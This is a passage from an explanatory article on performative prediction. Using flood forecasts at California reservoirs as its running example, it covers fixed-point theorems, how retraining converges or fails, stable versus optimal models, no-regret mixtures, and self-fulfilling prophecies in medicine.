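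FIRO is spreading to other dams. Sonoma Water says interim FIRO operations increased storage by 8% at Lake Sonoma, the larger reservoir in the same basin. At Prado Dam in southern California, operators have been allowed since February 2025 to fill the lake to 508 feet instead of 505, and they stored an extra 628 acre-feet in 2025–26, according to CW3E. Both dams could have new manuals by 2030. An assessment of Lake Oroville and New Bullards Bar found that FIRO and a planned second spillway could lower flood peaks there (California Department of Water Resources' *Report Shows Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations Can Increase Region Resilience*), but the change would first have to be evaluated in a manual update for both dams.

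FIRO could save 100 to 160 billion gallons of water a year across California (roughly 300,000 to 490,000 acre-feet), according to Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *Study* (2026). The estimate comes from CW3E, which helps run the programme and so has an interest in the result.

### Forecasts of inflow and of flow below the dam

The Corps can change the flow at Hopland by opening a gate, but it can't change the flow into Lake Mendocino. Acting on an inflow forecast therefore doesn't make the forecast more or less accurate.

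This is why researchers can test inflow forecasts in the usual way. In *Synthetic Ensemble Forecasts*, Brodeur, Taylor and colleagues studied past forecasts for five Californian reservoirs, including Lake Mendocino, alongside estimates of natural flow. They left out forecasts for points downstream.

A forecast of a reservoir's inflow can affect that inflow when there are dams upstream. Millerton Lake, for example, lies below a chain of dams on the San Joaquin River, so its inflow depends on other operators, who may be reading the same forecasts. If a forecast led one of them to hold water back, it could change how much water reaches Millerton.

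To predict the flow below a dam, a forecaster can first predict the inflow and then how the operator will respond to it. This works as long as the operator responds only to the inflow forecast. If the operator also adjusts the release based on the forecast for the river below, the forecaster has to predict the operator's response to that downstream forecast before publishing it.

### Self-defeating and self-fulfilling forecasts

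A forecast is self-defeating when people's response to it makes it false. A flood warning can lead an operator to empty part of a reservoir, which then absorbs the flood. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a traffic service that predicts a road will be empty, which leads drivers to fill it.

A forecast is self-fulfilling when people's response to it makes it true. If growers hear that a river will run low and all rush to fill their ponds, their pumping can cause the low flow. A rumour that a bank will fail can likewise cause the failure if depositors hurry to withdraw their money.

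The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this problem made it impossible to forecast the economy using only economic theory and statistics. If a forecast has enough authority and reach, people change their plans in response. Their new plans change the economy, so the forecast no longer describes what will happen. Morgenstern thought this distinguished forecasts of social events from those of natural events.

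If a forecaster corrected a forecast to allow for people's reactions, people would react to the corrected forecast, which would then need its own correction, and so on. Morgenstern's argument seems convincing if these corrections never end.

### The reply of Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon

Two papers from 1954 showed that a forecast can change the outcome and still come true. *The Predictability of Social Events*, by Grunberg and Modigliani, considered price forecasts, and a paper by Herbert Simon considered election forecasts that win or lose votes for the leading candidate. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished public forecasts from private ones, which change nothing because nobody else hears them, and asked when a public forecast can still be correct after people react to it.

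Let $F$ be the published forecast and $R(F)$ the outcome that follows from it. The rule $R$ is called the reaction function. A public forecast is correct if

$$R(F) = F$$

Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon proved that one exists if the reaction is bounded and continuous. Bounded means outcomes stay within a range from $a$ to $b$, and continuous means a very small change in the forecast never causes a jump in the outcome.

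With a single number to forecast, the proof is short. Consider the difference $R(F) - F$:

1. If the forecaster publishes the lowest possible value, $a$, the outcome can't be lower, so the difference is zero or more.
2. If the forecaster publishes the highest possible value, $b$, the outcome can't be higher, so the difference is zero or less.
3. Since $R$ is continuous, the difference changes without jumps as $F$ moves from $a$ to $b$, so it must equal zero somewhere on the way.

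Suppose a storm would send a peak of 120 m³/s past a town if nobody intervened. The operator of a dam upstream reads the public forecast for the town and makes room in the lake to hold back part of the storm. The higher the forecast, the more room the operator makes, and the peak becomes

$$R(F) = 120 - 0.5F$$

A forecast of 120 is correct if it stays private, but publishing it lowers the peak to 60, so the forecast is wrong by 60. To find a forecast that stays correct once published, the forecaster solves $F = 120 - 0.5F$, which gives $F = 80$. When 80 is published, the operator makes room for 40, and the peak is 80. The forecaster can solve the equation once, so the endless corrections that seemed to support Morgenstern are unnecessary.

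A correct forecast isn't always the most useful one, though. If the forecaster publishes 80, the town's peak is 80. Publishing 120 would have been wrong, but it would have reduced the peak to 60. The theorem shows that a public forecast can be correct, but not that publishing it will make people better off.

### An operator with a threshold

Suppose instead that the operator releases a fixed amount of water before the storm only if the forecast is at least 100 m³/s. The peak is 60 m³/s with the release and 120 m³/s without it. The table compares the two operators.

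| Published forecast | Peak with a gradual response | Peak with a threshold at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 90 | 120 |
| 80 | 80 | 120 |
| 99 | 70.5 | 120 |
| 100 | 70 | 60 |
| 120 | 60 | 60 |

No forecast is correct for the second operator. Any forecast of 100 or more is at least 40 too high, and any forecast below 100 is more than 20 too low. Publishing a number just under 100 gives the smallest error, but it also lets the whole flood through.

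Turner and colleagues note that many reservoir operators use thresholds, releasing water in steps as a lake rises. CW3E's *Comparing the Robustness of Forecast-Informed Reservoir Operating Policies under Forecast Uncertainty* (2026) describes three possible release policies for Lake Oroville. One triggers releases using a high estimate of the next five days' inflow, the 70th percentile of the forecasts. This causes no problem for the inflow forecast, but a similar trigger based on a public forecast for the river downstream could make that forecast wrong whatever value it gave.

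Critics have objected to Simon's use of continuous quantities, since votes come in whole numbers. In practice, small steps do little harm. If the outcome jumps down past the forecast at some point, a forecaster who publishes a number right next to the jump is wrong by at most about half the jump's size. If 60 growers each start pumping 1 cfs at a different forecast level, the error is at most about half a cfs. If a single dam operator can change the flow by 60 m³/s at once, the error can reach about 30 m³/s, and rivers often have just one operator in that position.

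The theorem also covers only fairly simple forecasts. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) extended the question to a model of a whole economy under uncertainty. In this model, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

### Publishing a probability

A forecaster can avoid the problem with thresholds by publishing the chance of a flood peak, provided the operator responds gradually to changes in that chance. Let $q$ be the published chance that the peak will be 120 rather than 60. The operator also considers things the forecaster can't see, such as electricity prices or farmers' needs, so they may make the early release one time but not another, even with the same forecast.

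Suppose the operator makes the early release with probability $q$. The true chance of a 120 peak is then $1 - q$, so a correct forecast has to satisfy

$$q = 1 - q$$

which gives $q = 0.5$. If the forecaster publishes a 50% chance of 120 and a 50% chance of 60, those are the true chances. The peak on each occasion is still one number or the other, but the probability changes smoothly with the forecast, so the 1954 proof applies to it.

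This solution disappears if the operator applies a strict threshold to the probability. If the operator releases water early whenever $q$ is at least 40%, publishing 40% or more makes the true chance zero, and publishing less makes it 100%. Under another policy in CW3E's Oroville study, the operator decides how far to lower the lake by counting how many forecasts in a set would put it above a given level. Forecasting with probabilities therefore doesn't guarantee a gradual response.

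Even then, the forecaster can choose at random what to publish. In the original threshold example, suppose the forecaster publishes 99.9 two-thirds of the time and 100 the rest of the time. The peak is 120 after the lower forecast and 60 after the higher one, so it averages

$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 120 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 60 = 100$$

When the forecast is about 100, the peak averages about 100. Statisticians call such forecasts calibrated, meaning that outcomes match them on average.

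Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved a much more general result of this kind. A forecaster can learn to make calibrated forecasts without knowing the reaction function, even if the function has jumps, as long as outcomes are bounded. The forecaster first runs an algorithm that adjusts a forecasting rule after each outcome, and saves every version of the rule. Each later forecast uses one of those versions, picked at random. The bound on the calibration error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of forecasts used for learning, so halving it takes four times as many forecasts.

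Perdomo also shows that calibrated forecasts may explain none of the variation in outcomes. This happens in the example above, where every forecast is about 100 and the peaks are 60 or 120. The average squared error is about 800, the same as the variance of the peaks, so the NSE is about 0. Always publishing 99.9 would cut the squared error to about 400, but the operator would then never make an early release.

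The learning could also take a long time. The simplest requirement is that forecasts and outcomes have the same overall average. By Perdomo's formula, a forecaster needs about 6,300 forecasts, or 17 years of daily forecasts, to guarantee with 95% confidence that the two averages differ by no more than a tenth of the possible range. The guarantee covers the worst case, so a forecaster might learn much faster, but the operator would have to react in the same way throughout.

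### Does the forecaster know the reaction?

The 1954 proof shows that a correct forecast exists but not how to find it. To solve $R(F) = F$ directly, a forecaster must know $R$, including how much people will believe the forecast. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, considers this requirement so demanding that public forecasters might never find the correct number.

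In the gradual example, the forecaster published 80 because it expected the operator to hold back half the forecast amount. Suppose the operator is more sceptical and holds back only a quarter. The peak is then 100, and the forecast is 20 too low. The correct forecast would have been 96. Ignoring the reaction and publishing 120 would have been worse, since the peak would have been 90 and the forecast 30 too high. But if the operator had held back less than a fifth of the forecast amount, publishing 120 would have given the smaller error. Allowing for people's reactions improves a forecast only if the forecaster has a reasonable idea of how strong they are.

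Sometimes even the direction of a forecast's effect is uncertain. Voters may move towards the party that leads in the polls (the bandwagon effect) or towards the one that trails (the underdog effect). Researchers disagree about how strong each effect is, according to *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* by Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues. In a survey experiment, *How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls?* found a bandwagon effect and no evidence of an underdog effect, but the result could differ in another election or group of voters.

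The correct forecast depends on whether people's reactions to it push the outcome up or down. In a two-party election, for example, one party might get 52% of the vote if nobody published a forecast. If the party gains half a point for every point its published forecast is above 50%, the correct forecast is 54%. If it loses half a point instead, the correct forecast is about 51.3%.

Forecasters on a managed river have some advantages over pollsters. They may have only one operator to understand, and often a written manual. The manual at Lake Mendocino leaves the extra storage to the Corps' discretion, so a forecaster who has read it can't always predict which of the permitted options the operator will choose.

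### Do people keep reacting in the same way?

Solving the equation also assumes that the reaction function stays the same after people see how the forecasts turn out. If the forecaster keeps publishing 120 and the actual peak keeps being 60, the operator may decide that the forecasts are double what they should be and make less room next time. An identical storm could then produce a much higher peak. An operator who noticed the random switching between 99.9 and 100 would probably also stop using 100 as a threshold.

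Palacio-Vera's own model allows people to revise their expectations after each error. Some people are "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, as drivers do when they avoid a busy road. The rest are "trackers", who do the same as others, like depositors in a bank run. If there are enough hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how much people believe it. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a public forecast can come true even when no correct private forecast was possible.

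These results are more encouraging for forecasters than the original theorem, because hermits' reactions pull the outcome back towards a stable value. However, they come from a model in which no individual has a noticeable effect, which fits traffic better than a river with one large dam. The model also can't show how quickly people revise their expectations, which determines whether a forecaster who keeps updating their own model can catch up with them.

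### More than one correct forecast

If a higher forecast always leads to a lower outcome, as in the flood example with a gradual response, only one forecast can be correct. Several can be correct when forecasts are self-fulfilling.

Imagine a river that will carry 100 cfs in August unless growers fill their ponds early. They leave the river alone if the public forecast is 90 cfs or more. At 50 cfs or less they all pump, which leaves 40 cfs in the river. Between those forecasts, more of them pump as the forecast falls, and the flow is

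$$R(F) = 40 + 1.5(F - 50)$$

Forecasts of 100, 40 and 70 cfs can all come true because of how growers respond to them. Nobody pumps after a forecast of 100, everybody pumps after a forecast of 40, and after a forecast of 70 some growers pump and leave exactly 70 cfs.

The forecast of 70 is unstable because a small mistake pushes the flow even further from 70. If the forecaster publishes 72, the flow will be 73, and if the forecaster publishes 68, it will be 67. Around 40 and 100, a small mistake doesn't change the flow. A forecaster with good data on the weather and the growers could therefore confidently publish either 40 or 100 and be right. Past accuracy wouldn't help anyone choose between them, although a forecast of 100 leaves two and a half times as much water in the river as a forecast of 40.

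## Does retraining fix a model that changes its own data?

A forecaster who doesn't know how people will react to a forecast can publish it, record what happens and retrain the model on the new data. Organisations often do this when a model's accuracy falls. Whether it works depends mainly on how strongly people react.

The dam operator holds back half of whatever peak the forecaster predicts, so a forecast of $F$ leads to a peak of $R(F) = 120 - 0.5F$ past the town. If the same storm keeps returning and the forecaster always publishes the latest peak as the next forecast, the first five forecasts are 120, 60, 90, 75 and 82.5. They approach 80, the only forecast that comes true, and each is half as far from 80 as the one before.

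Suppose the storm would send 200 m³/s past the town, and a more nervous operator holds back one and a half times the forecast. The peak is then $R(F) = 200 - 1.5F$. A forecast of 80 would again come true, but retraining moves away from it. Starting from 90, the next forecasts are 65, 102.5, 46.25 and 130.6. A peak can't be below zero, so the forecasts eventually alternate between 0 and 200. After a forecast of 0, the operator does nothing and the whole flood arrives. After a forecast of 200, the operator holds back all of it. At that stage, each retrained model fits its latest data perfectly but misses the next storm's peak by 200 m³/s.

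### Stable and optimal models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in a paper also titled *Performative Prediction*, gave a general account of this process. They write $\theta$ for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that appears once the model is in use. They call $\mathcal{D}$ the distribution map. It serves the same purpose as the reaction function, but it gives a distribution instead of a single outcome and also covers changes in the model's inputs. A bank's credit model may lead applicants to open or close credit lines, which changes the inputs. It may also lead the bank to charge some applicants more interest, which makes them more likely to default.

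The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that its own use produces:

$$\text{PR}(\theta) = E_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}[\ell(z;\theta)]$$

Here $z$ is one data point, with its inputs and outcome, and $\ell$ is the loss, for example the squared error. A stable model $\theta_{PS}$ and an optimal model $\theta_{PO}$ satisfy

$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta} E_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})}[\ell(z;\theta)], \qquad \theta_{PO} = \arg\min_{\theta} E_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}[\ell(z;\theta)]$$

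A stable model has the lowest loss of any model on the data that appear while the stable model is in use, so retraining produces the same model again. To find the optimal model, one has to score each candidate on the data that it would produce.

### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining leads to a stable model under three conditions:

- **Sensitivity.** If two models' parameters differ by a distance $d$, the data they produce differ by at most $\varepsilon d$. The distance between two sets of data is the least average distance one would have to move the points to turn one set into the other.
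- **Smoothness.** The slope of the loss, as the parameters vary, changes by at most $\beta$ for each unit of change in the data.
- **Strong convexity.** The loss curves upwards everywhere at least as sharply as a parabola whose slope rises by $\gamma$ per unit.

If $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, retraining converges to a stable model from any starting point, and there is only one. After $k$ rounds,

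$$\|\theta_k - \theta_{PS}\| \le \left(\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\right)^k \|\theta_0 - \theta_{PS}\|$$

The proof compares what happens after a forecaster deploys two models, $\theta$ and $\theta'$, that are a distance $d$ apart. Let $G(\theta)$ be the model that retraining gives after $\theta$ is deployed.

1. By sensitivity, the two sets of data differ by at most $\varepsilon d$.
2. By smoothness, the slope of the average loss at any given model differs by at most $\beta\varepsilon d$ between the two sets.
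3. The slope at $G(\theta')$ is zero on the data from $\theta'$, because $G(\theta')$ minimises the loss there. On the data from $\theta$, the slope at $G(\theta')$ is therefore at most $\beta\varepsilon d$.
4. By strong convexity, the slope rises by at least $\gamma$ per unit of distance from the minimum, so $G(\theta')$ lies within $\beta\varepsilon d/\gamma$ of $G(\theta)$.

(Step 3 assumes that the minimum isn't at the edge of the permitted range, but the full proof covers that case too.) One round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between any two models by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. If this factor is below 1, retraining is a contraction, so repeating it from any starting model converges to the one model that retraining leaves unchanged.

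For a single forecast with squared error, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 2, so the condition is $\varepsilon < 1$. The operator who holds back half the forecast has $\varepsilon = 0.5$, which explains why the error halved in each round. The nervous operator has $\varepsilon = 1.5$.

*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) notes that convergence slows as the factor approaches 1. With a factor of 0.5, a distance of 40 m³/s shrinks to 2.5 m³/s in four rounds. With a factor of 0.95, the same reduction can take 55 rounds, which on a river could mean 55 major storms.

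Retraining can fail if any of the conditions is missing. Perdomo and colleagues give an example where the model is a number between −1 and 1 and the loss is a straight line, so it has no curvature. The lowest loss is always at one end of the range, and even a tiny reaction from people can switch which end. Retraining jumps between −1 and 1 forever, even though 0 is stable.

A threshold violates the sensitivity condition because the outcome jumps when the forecast crosses it. The operator releases water early only if the forecast is at least 100 m³/s, so a forecaster who retrains on the latest peak will alternate between forecasts of 120 and 60 m³/s and be wrong by 60 m³/s every time.

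### A stable forecast can have a higher error

Return to the operator who holds back half the forecast, and suppose that larger interventions have less predictable results. The average peak is still $120 - 0.5F$, but its variance is now $9F$. The expected squared error of a forecast is the square of its average error plus the variance:

$$\text{PR}(F) = (120 - 1.5F)^2 + 9F$$

| Forecast | Average peak | Squared average error | Variance | Expected squared error |
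|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 | 0 | 720 | 720 |
| 78 | 81 | 9 | 702 | 711 |
| 76 | 82 | 36 | 684 | 720 |

The forecast of 80 m³/s is stable and right on average, but a forecast of 78 has the lowest error, even though it is 3 m³/s too low on average. The lower forecast leads the operator to intervene less, which makes the river easier to predict but also raises the town's average peak slightly, from 80 to 81. Retraining on the resulting data would move the forecast to 81, so the forecast with the lowest error isn't stable.

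Hardt and Mendler-Dünner divide a model's performative risk into learning, which means fitting the current data, and steering, which means shifting the data towards something easier to predict. Moving the forecast from 80 to 78 raises the error on the current data from 720 to 724, but the resulting change in the data lowers it by 13, to 711. This example doesn't show whether a system trained for accuracy would find such a forecast by itself.

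When people's reactions make a forecast come true, the lowest error can come from exaggeration. Perdomo and colleagues use the example of a coin whose chance of heads depends on a visible sign $x$, which is either 1 or −1, and on the forecast. The forecast chance is $\tfrac12 + \theta x$ and the true chance is $\tfrac12 + \mu x + \varepsilon\theta x$. The stable and optimal models are

$$\theta_{PS} = \frac{\mu}{1-\varepsilon}, \qquad \theta_{PO} = \frac{\mu}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

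With $\mu = 0.2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the stable model predicts a 72.2% chance of heads when $x$ is 1, which is correct. The optimal model predicts 75%, and the true chance becomes 72.5%. This prediction is slightly too high, but it makes the coin a little more predictable, and the expected squared error falls from 0.2006 to 0.2000.

### How far apart can they be?

The differences in these examples are small. Perdomo and colleagues proved that the stable and optimal models are at most $2L\varepsilon/\gamma$ apart, where $L$ is the most the loss can change per unit of change in the data. If people barely react, $\varepsilon$ is close to zero and so is the gap.

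When reactions to the model are stronger, this limit may not rule out much. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stable models can be far from optimal. They also found cases in which a stable model has the highest performative risk of any model.

An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose growers respond to the published chance $q$ that a river will run low, and their pumping makes the true chance $0.05 + 0.9q$. The sensitivity is 0.9, so retraining converges, and the only stable forecast is 50%. Its expected squared error is 0.25. Announcing either 0% or 100% gives an error of only 0.05, and every other forecast falls in between. Retraining therefore leads to the least accurate forecast. The limit on the gap between the two models is 1.8 here, which rules nothing out because two forecasts can differ by at most 1.

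A forecaster who predicted 50% would see no sign of a problem, because about half the years would be dry and no other forecast would fit those years better. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber for this reason. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), explains that a forecaster can check whether a model is stable using only the data that appear while it is in use, but would have to know how people would react to every other model to check whether it is optimal.

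Miller and colleagues identified conditions under which the performative risk has a single minimum that a forecaster can reach by small steps. The risk in the table has this shape, but finding the optimal forecast by experiment would be impractical on a real river. Publishing a forecast of 79 gives an expected squared error of about 713, and publishing 81 gives about 731. Squared errors vary so much from storm to storm that a forecaster would need roughly 25,000 storms with each forecast to detect the difference reliably, if the peaks are normally distributed. About 320 storms would be enough to check that peaks after a forecast of 80 average within 3 m³/s of 80. A website with millions of visitors could run both tests in a day.

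### Training on all past data

So far the forecaster has retrained only on data from the latest model, but keeping the older data can make a large difference. If a forecaster facing the nervous operator starts at 90 and then always publishes the average of all peaks so far, the next four forecasts are 65, 83.75, 80.6 and 80.2. The average changes less with each new storm, so the operator's overreactions cancel out instead of growing.

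With the threshold operator, averaging brings the forecasts close to 100 and produces the same mix of peaks as choosing at random between 99.9 and 100. Although no single forecast is stable, the mixture is stable in the weaker sense that no fixed forecast would have had a lower average error on the same peaks.

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, proved that "no-regret" algorithms lead to a stable mixture of models for any distribution map, with or without jumps. The total loss of such an algorithm may exceed that of the best fixed model chosen in hindsight, but the excess per round shrinks towards zero. To form the mixture, a forecaster saves every model the algorithm produces and picks one at random for each new prediction. The mixture becomes stable as the number of rounds grows. Retraining on all past data is a no-regret algorithm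 when the loss is strongly convex.

A no-regret algorithm's guarantee still holds when people react to its forecasts, however they react. The algorithm has to do well even against an opponent who picks each round's data after seeing its model, and people reacting to a forecast can't be worse than that opponent. For the threshold operator, Farina and Perdomo's formula gives an expected squared error for the mixture within about 200 of the best fixed forecast's after 100 storms, and within about 28 after 1,000. The error itself is about 800.

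The mixture is stable in this sense but not optimal, since always publishing 99.9 would halve the error. The theorem's comparison uses the peaks that actually occurred, but a forecaster who had always published 99.9 would have seen different peaks.

Mixtures also avoid a computational problem. When the forecast is a single number, like the peak, you can find a stable one by solving an equation. But Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that finding a single stable model with many parameters is "PPAD-hard" even when the factor $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is only slightly above 1. Nobody knows a fast method for PPAD-hard problems, which include finding an equilibrium in a general game.

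The remaining difficulty is the number of models a forecaster has to release. A social media platform may gather hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives a method whose number of releases grows in proportion to the number of parameters and only with the logarithm of the accuracy required. Making the result a thousand times more accurate takes about ten times as many releases as making it twice as accurate. If the factor is 1 or less, averaging the models in the method's mixture also gives a single stable model. But because the number of releases grows with the number of parameters, even this method could require far too many for a neural network, which can have millions of parameters.

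### When the world changes as well

Keeping old data becomes a disadvantage when something other than the forecast changes the outcome. Suppose the operator holds back half the forecast flow, and each storm would send 5 m³/s more past the town than the last if none were held back. The table compares the two ways of retraining.

| Situation | Retraining on the latest peak | Retraining on all past peaks |
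|---|---|---|
| $R(F) = 120 - 0.5F$ | Approaches 80 | Approaches 80 |
| $R(F) = 200 - 1.5F$ | Swings between 0 and 200 | Approaches 80 |
| $R(F) = 120 - 0.5F$, with storms growing by 5 each time | About 3 too low | About 60 too low after 30 storms, and getting worse |

A forecaster who sees accuracy falling may not know why. Old data help if the forecast itself is causing the shift, but hurt if the cause is a new release rule or a changing climate.

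Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, study both kinds of shift together. In their model, the data in round $t$ come from a mixture:

$$\mathcal{D}_t(\theta) = (1-\alpha_t)\,\mathcal{D}(\theta) + \alpha_t P_t$$

The share $\alpha_t$ of the data comes from a distribution $P_t$ that the forecast doesn't affect but that may change over time. On the river, these data could come from storms that arrive when the lake is too full for the operator to hold back any water.

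This unaffected share makes retraining more stable. The condition for convergence becomes $\varepsilon < \gamma/((1-\alpha)\beta)$, where $\alpha$ is the smallest unaffected share in any round. For the nervous operator, with $\varepsilon = 1.5$, retraining on a large batch of recent storms would converge if more than a third of them were storms the operator couldn't respond to.

However, the stable model now moves whenever $P_t$ does. Lee and Zrnic add up the retrained model's extra loss relative to each round's stable model. They prove that this total is at most proportional to the initial distance from the stable model plus the distance the stable model has moved since. Retraining on the latest data therefore works well when outside conditions change slowly, but poorly when they make large, frequent jumps.

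A credit-scoring simulation based on records of 30,000 credit-card customers tested the theory. When the unaffected group changed at random each round, the extra loss was lower if that group soon became a small share of the data. When the group stayed the same, the extra loss was lowest if it made up all the data. Both results fit the theory, though the researchers also chose the formula for how customers react.

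### Reactions that take time

The original theory assumes that people finish reacting before the forecaster collects new data. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that traffic may settle within hours of a navigation app changing its routes, while loan applicants may take years to learn how a bank's model works.

A forecaster who checks too early will underestimate the reaction. Suppose the average peak has been 120, the forecaster starts publishing 120, and the operator closes half of the remaining gap to the full response with each storm. The next three peaks are 90, 75 and 67.5, and later peaks approach 60. After one storm the forecast is wrong by 30, half of the eventual error of 60.

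Researchers call an environment stateful when the data depend on their own previous state as well as on the current model. The outcome in such an environment is stable only if the data have stopped changing while the model is in use and the model is the best one for those data.

Slow reactions can also make retraining safer. If the nervous operator moves only halfway each time and the forecaster retrains after every storm, the next peak is

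$$0.5y + 0.5(200 - 1.5y) = 100 - 0.25y$$

where $y$ is the latest peak and also the new forecast. The distance from 80 now shrinks to a quarter each round instead of growing. But if people's reactions make forecasts come true, a slow response only delays the movement away from an unstable forecast.

Farina and Perdomo extended their no-regret result to environments with any kind of memory. The result again guarantees only that no fixed model would have had a much lower average loss on the data that arrived. A different series of forecasts might have left the reservoir, or the public, in a better state.

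### Several forecasters at once

Two forecasters who would each converge alone can make the system unstable together. Imagine two dams above the town, whose operators read different forecasts. Each operator holds back three-quarters of the forecast they read, so the peak is

$$200 - 0.75F_1 - 0.75F_2$$

If one forecaster never changes their forecast, the other's retraining converges with a factor of 0.75. If both start at 90 and retrain after every storm, their combined effect is the same as the nervous operator's, and the forecasts swing between 0 and 200. Either forecaster could test their own effect on the river and conclude that retraining was safe.

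Farina and Perdomo describe an earlier theorem that guarantees convergence if the squares of the forecasters' separate factors add up to less than 1. Here the squares add up to 1.125. If every factor is 0.5, the guarantee covers three forecasters but not four. The condition becomes harder to meet as more navigation apps or advertising platforms respond to the same people.

Farina and Perdomo showed that the forecasters don't need to meet this condition if each uses a no-regret algorithm. The mixture of their joint forecasts over time then becomes stable, meaning that no forecaster could do better by switching alone to a fixed model. In the example with two dams, both forecasters would approach 80 if each published the average of all past peaks. Forecasters don't have to know about each other, but they all have to use such an algorithm, and nobody can make a competitor do so.

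### From pilot users to the wider public

Organisations often try a model on a small group before releasing it to everyone. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) examines how much such a trial shows when both groups react to the predictions. In the worst case, the pilot users' reactions make the predictions come true, while the wider public's reactions make them wrong. A routing app might seem accurate in San Francisco because drivers there follow it, then fail across the Bay Area because drivers elsewhere do the opposite. More retraining on the pilot users would strengthen the false impression that the model is accurate.

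Rodemann and colleagues proved upper limits on how much worse a model can perform on the public than on the pilot group. These limits are higher when a larger share of pilot users have data that change after the predictions. A job centre that uses its model to help more people therefore learns less about how well the model would perform elsewhere.

They illustrated this with the records of 60,147 people in Germany who lost their jobs in 2012. Within 14 days, at least one recorded feature had changed for 1,816 of them, or 3%. With 95% confidence, the loss on the whole population could then exceed the loss on the sample by at most 0.3, of which 0.01 came from sampling error and 0.29 from the changes. For comparison, predicting a 50% chance for everyone gives a loss of 0.69.

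This limit is a worst case rather than a measurement, and it is too loose to be of much practical use. Rodemann and colleagues had no record of any predictions made for these job seekers, so they treated the changes as if a model had caused them, and they present the exercise as an illustration.

Their advice goes against the usual practice of retraining. To get the strongest guarantee for the wider public, an organisation should release the first model, trained before anyone reacted, and use the later pilot data only to estimate how many people react. This makes sense if the public might react in any direction. It would be bad advice for the forecaster in the dam example, where the same operator reads every forecast. The first model there predicts 120 but the outcome is 60, and the forecaster needs the data on the operator's reactions to reach the forecast of 80.

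### Does the theory describe real systems?

The most serious objection is that forecasters seldom know the distribution map. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no real-world dataset that records one. To build one, researchers would have to release many models and record how people responded to each. This would be expensive and sometimes unethical, and the map would cover only the models they released.

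Most experiments therefore simulate people's reactions. Perdomo and colleagues used real credit data on 18,357 people, but assumed that everyone adjusts three of the ten features, such as the number of open credit lines, by a simple formula. Retraining converged within a few rounds when the assumed reaction was weak and failed to converge when it was strong. The theorem's condition held only for the weakest reaction they tried, so retraining can also converge when the condition isn't met. The experiment confirms the mathematics under its assumptions, but doesn't show how real borrowers behave.

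Retraining doesn't require knowing the map from models to the data they produce, because the forecaster only has to release a model and collect the data that follow. Farina and Perdomo's guarantee holds without any estimate of how strongly people react. Other researchers look for models that hold up even if the assumed map is somewhat wrong, according to *Federated Bilevel Performative Prediction* (2026). Neither approach helps much when people react slowly and each model can only be tested by releasing it. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no solution for that case.

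Retraining also depends on having data on the right outcomes. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026), a review of 84 works, describes lenders whose new data include only the loans their model approved. If the model wrongly rejects a group of reliable borrowers, the lender will never get the repayment records needed to correct the error.

Another objection is to the requirement that small changes in a model have only small effects. Farina and Perdomo call this "patently false in practice", because doctors, schools and other users often act only when a prediction crosses a cut-off. Their mixtures of models remove the requirement, but the forecaster then has to pick a model at random. A school district could do this for thousands of students, but it would be much harder to justify for a single public flood warning.

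The original theorem doesn't apply to neural networks, because their loss isn't convex in their parameters. In *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023) made the distribution map depend on a model's predictions instead of its parameters, so two networks that make the same predictions produce the same data. This is more realistic, since a dam operator sees the forecast and not the network's weights. The loss then has to be strongly convex only in the predictions, and squared error meets this condition even for a neural network. The predictions must still have a weak and gradual effect on the data, so the new theorem doesn't cover an LSTM whose forecasts trigger a release at 100 m³/s.

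## How large are these effects outside hydrology?

Most of the reactions described so far are invented or simulated. In finance and education, researchers have measured what happened after people received real forecasts. The evidence for medicine and self-driving cars comes mainly from proofs and simulations.

### Survival forecasts in medicine

Hospitals use models to predict outcomes such as whether a patient will survive the next six months. Doctors sometimes treat the patients with the worst outlook more aggressively, such as by giving cholesterol-lowering drugs to people at high risk of a heart attack. When a treatment is scarce or has severe side effects, they may instead reserve it for patients with the best outlook.

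Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues showed in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) that this second practice can harm patients while the model still appears accurate. In their hypothetical example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to all its end-stage cancer patients and wants to spare some of them the side effects. Its staff build a survival model from past records and stop giving radiotherapy to the patients with the shortest predicted survival, who have fast-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients it was helping.

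The table gives invented figures for 100 patients of each kind.

| | Slow-growing tumours | Fast-growing tumours |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors at six months when everyone gets radiotherapy | 60 | 40 |
| Model's forecast of survival | 60% | 40% |
| Radiotherapy under the new policy | Yes | No |
| Survivors at six months under the new policy | 60 | 20 |

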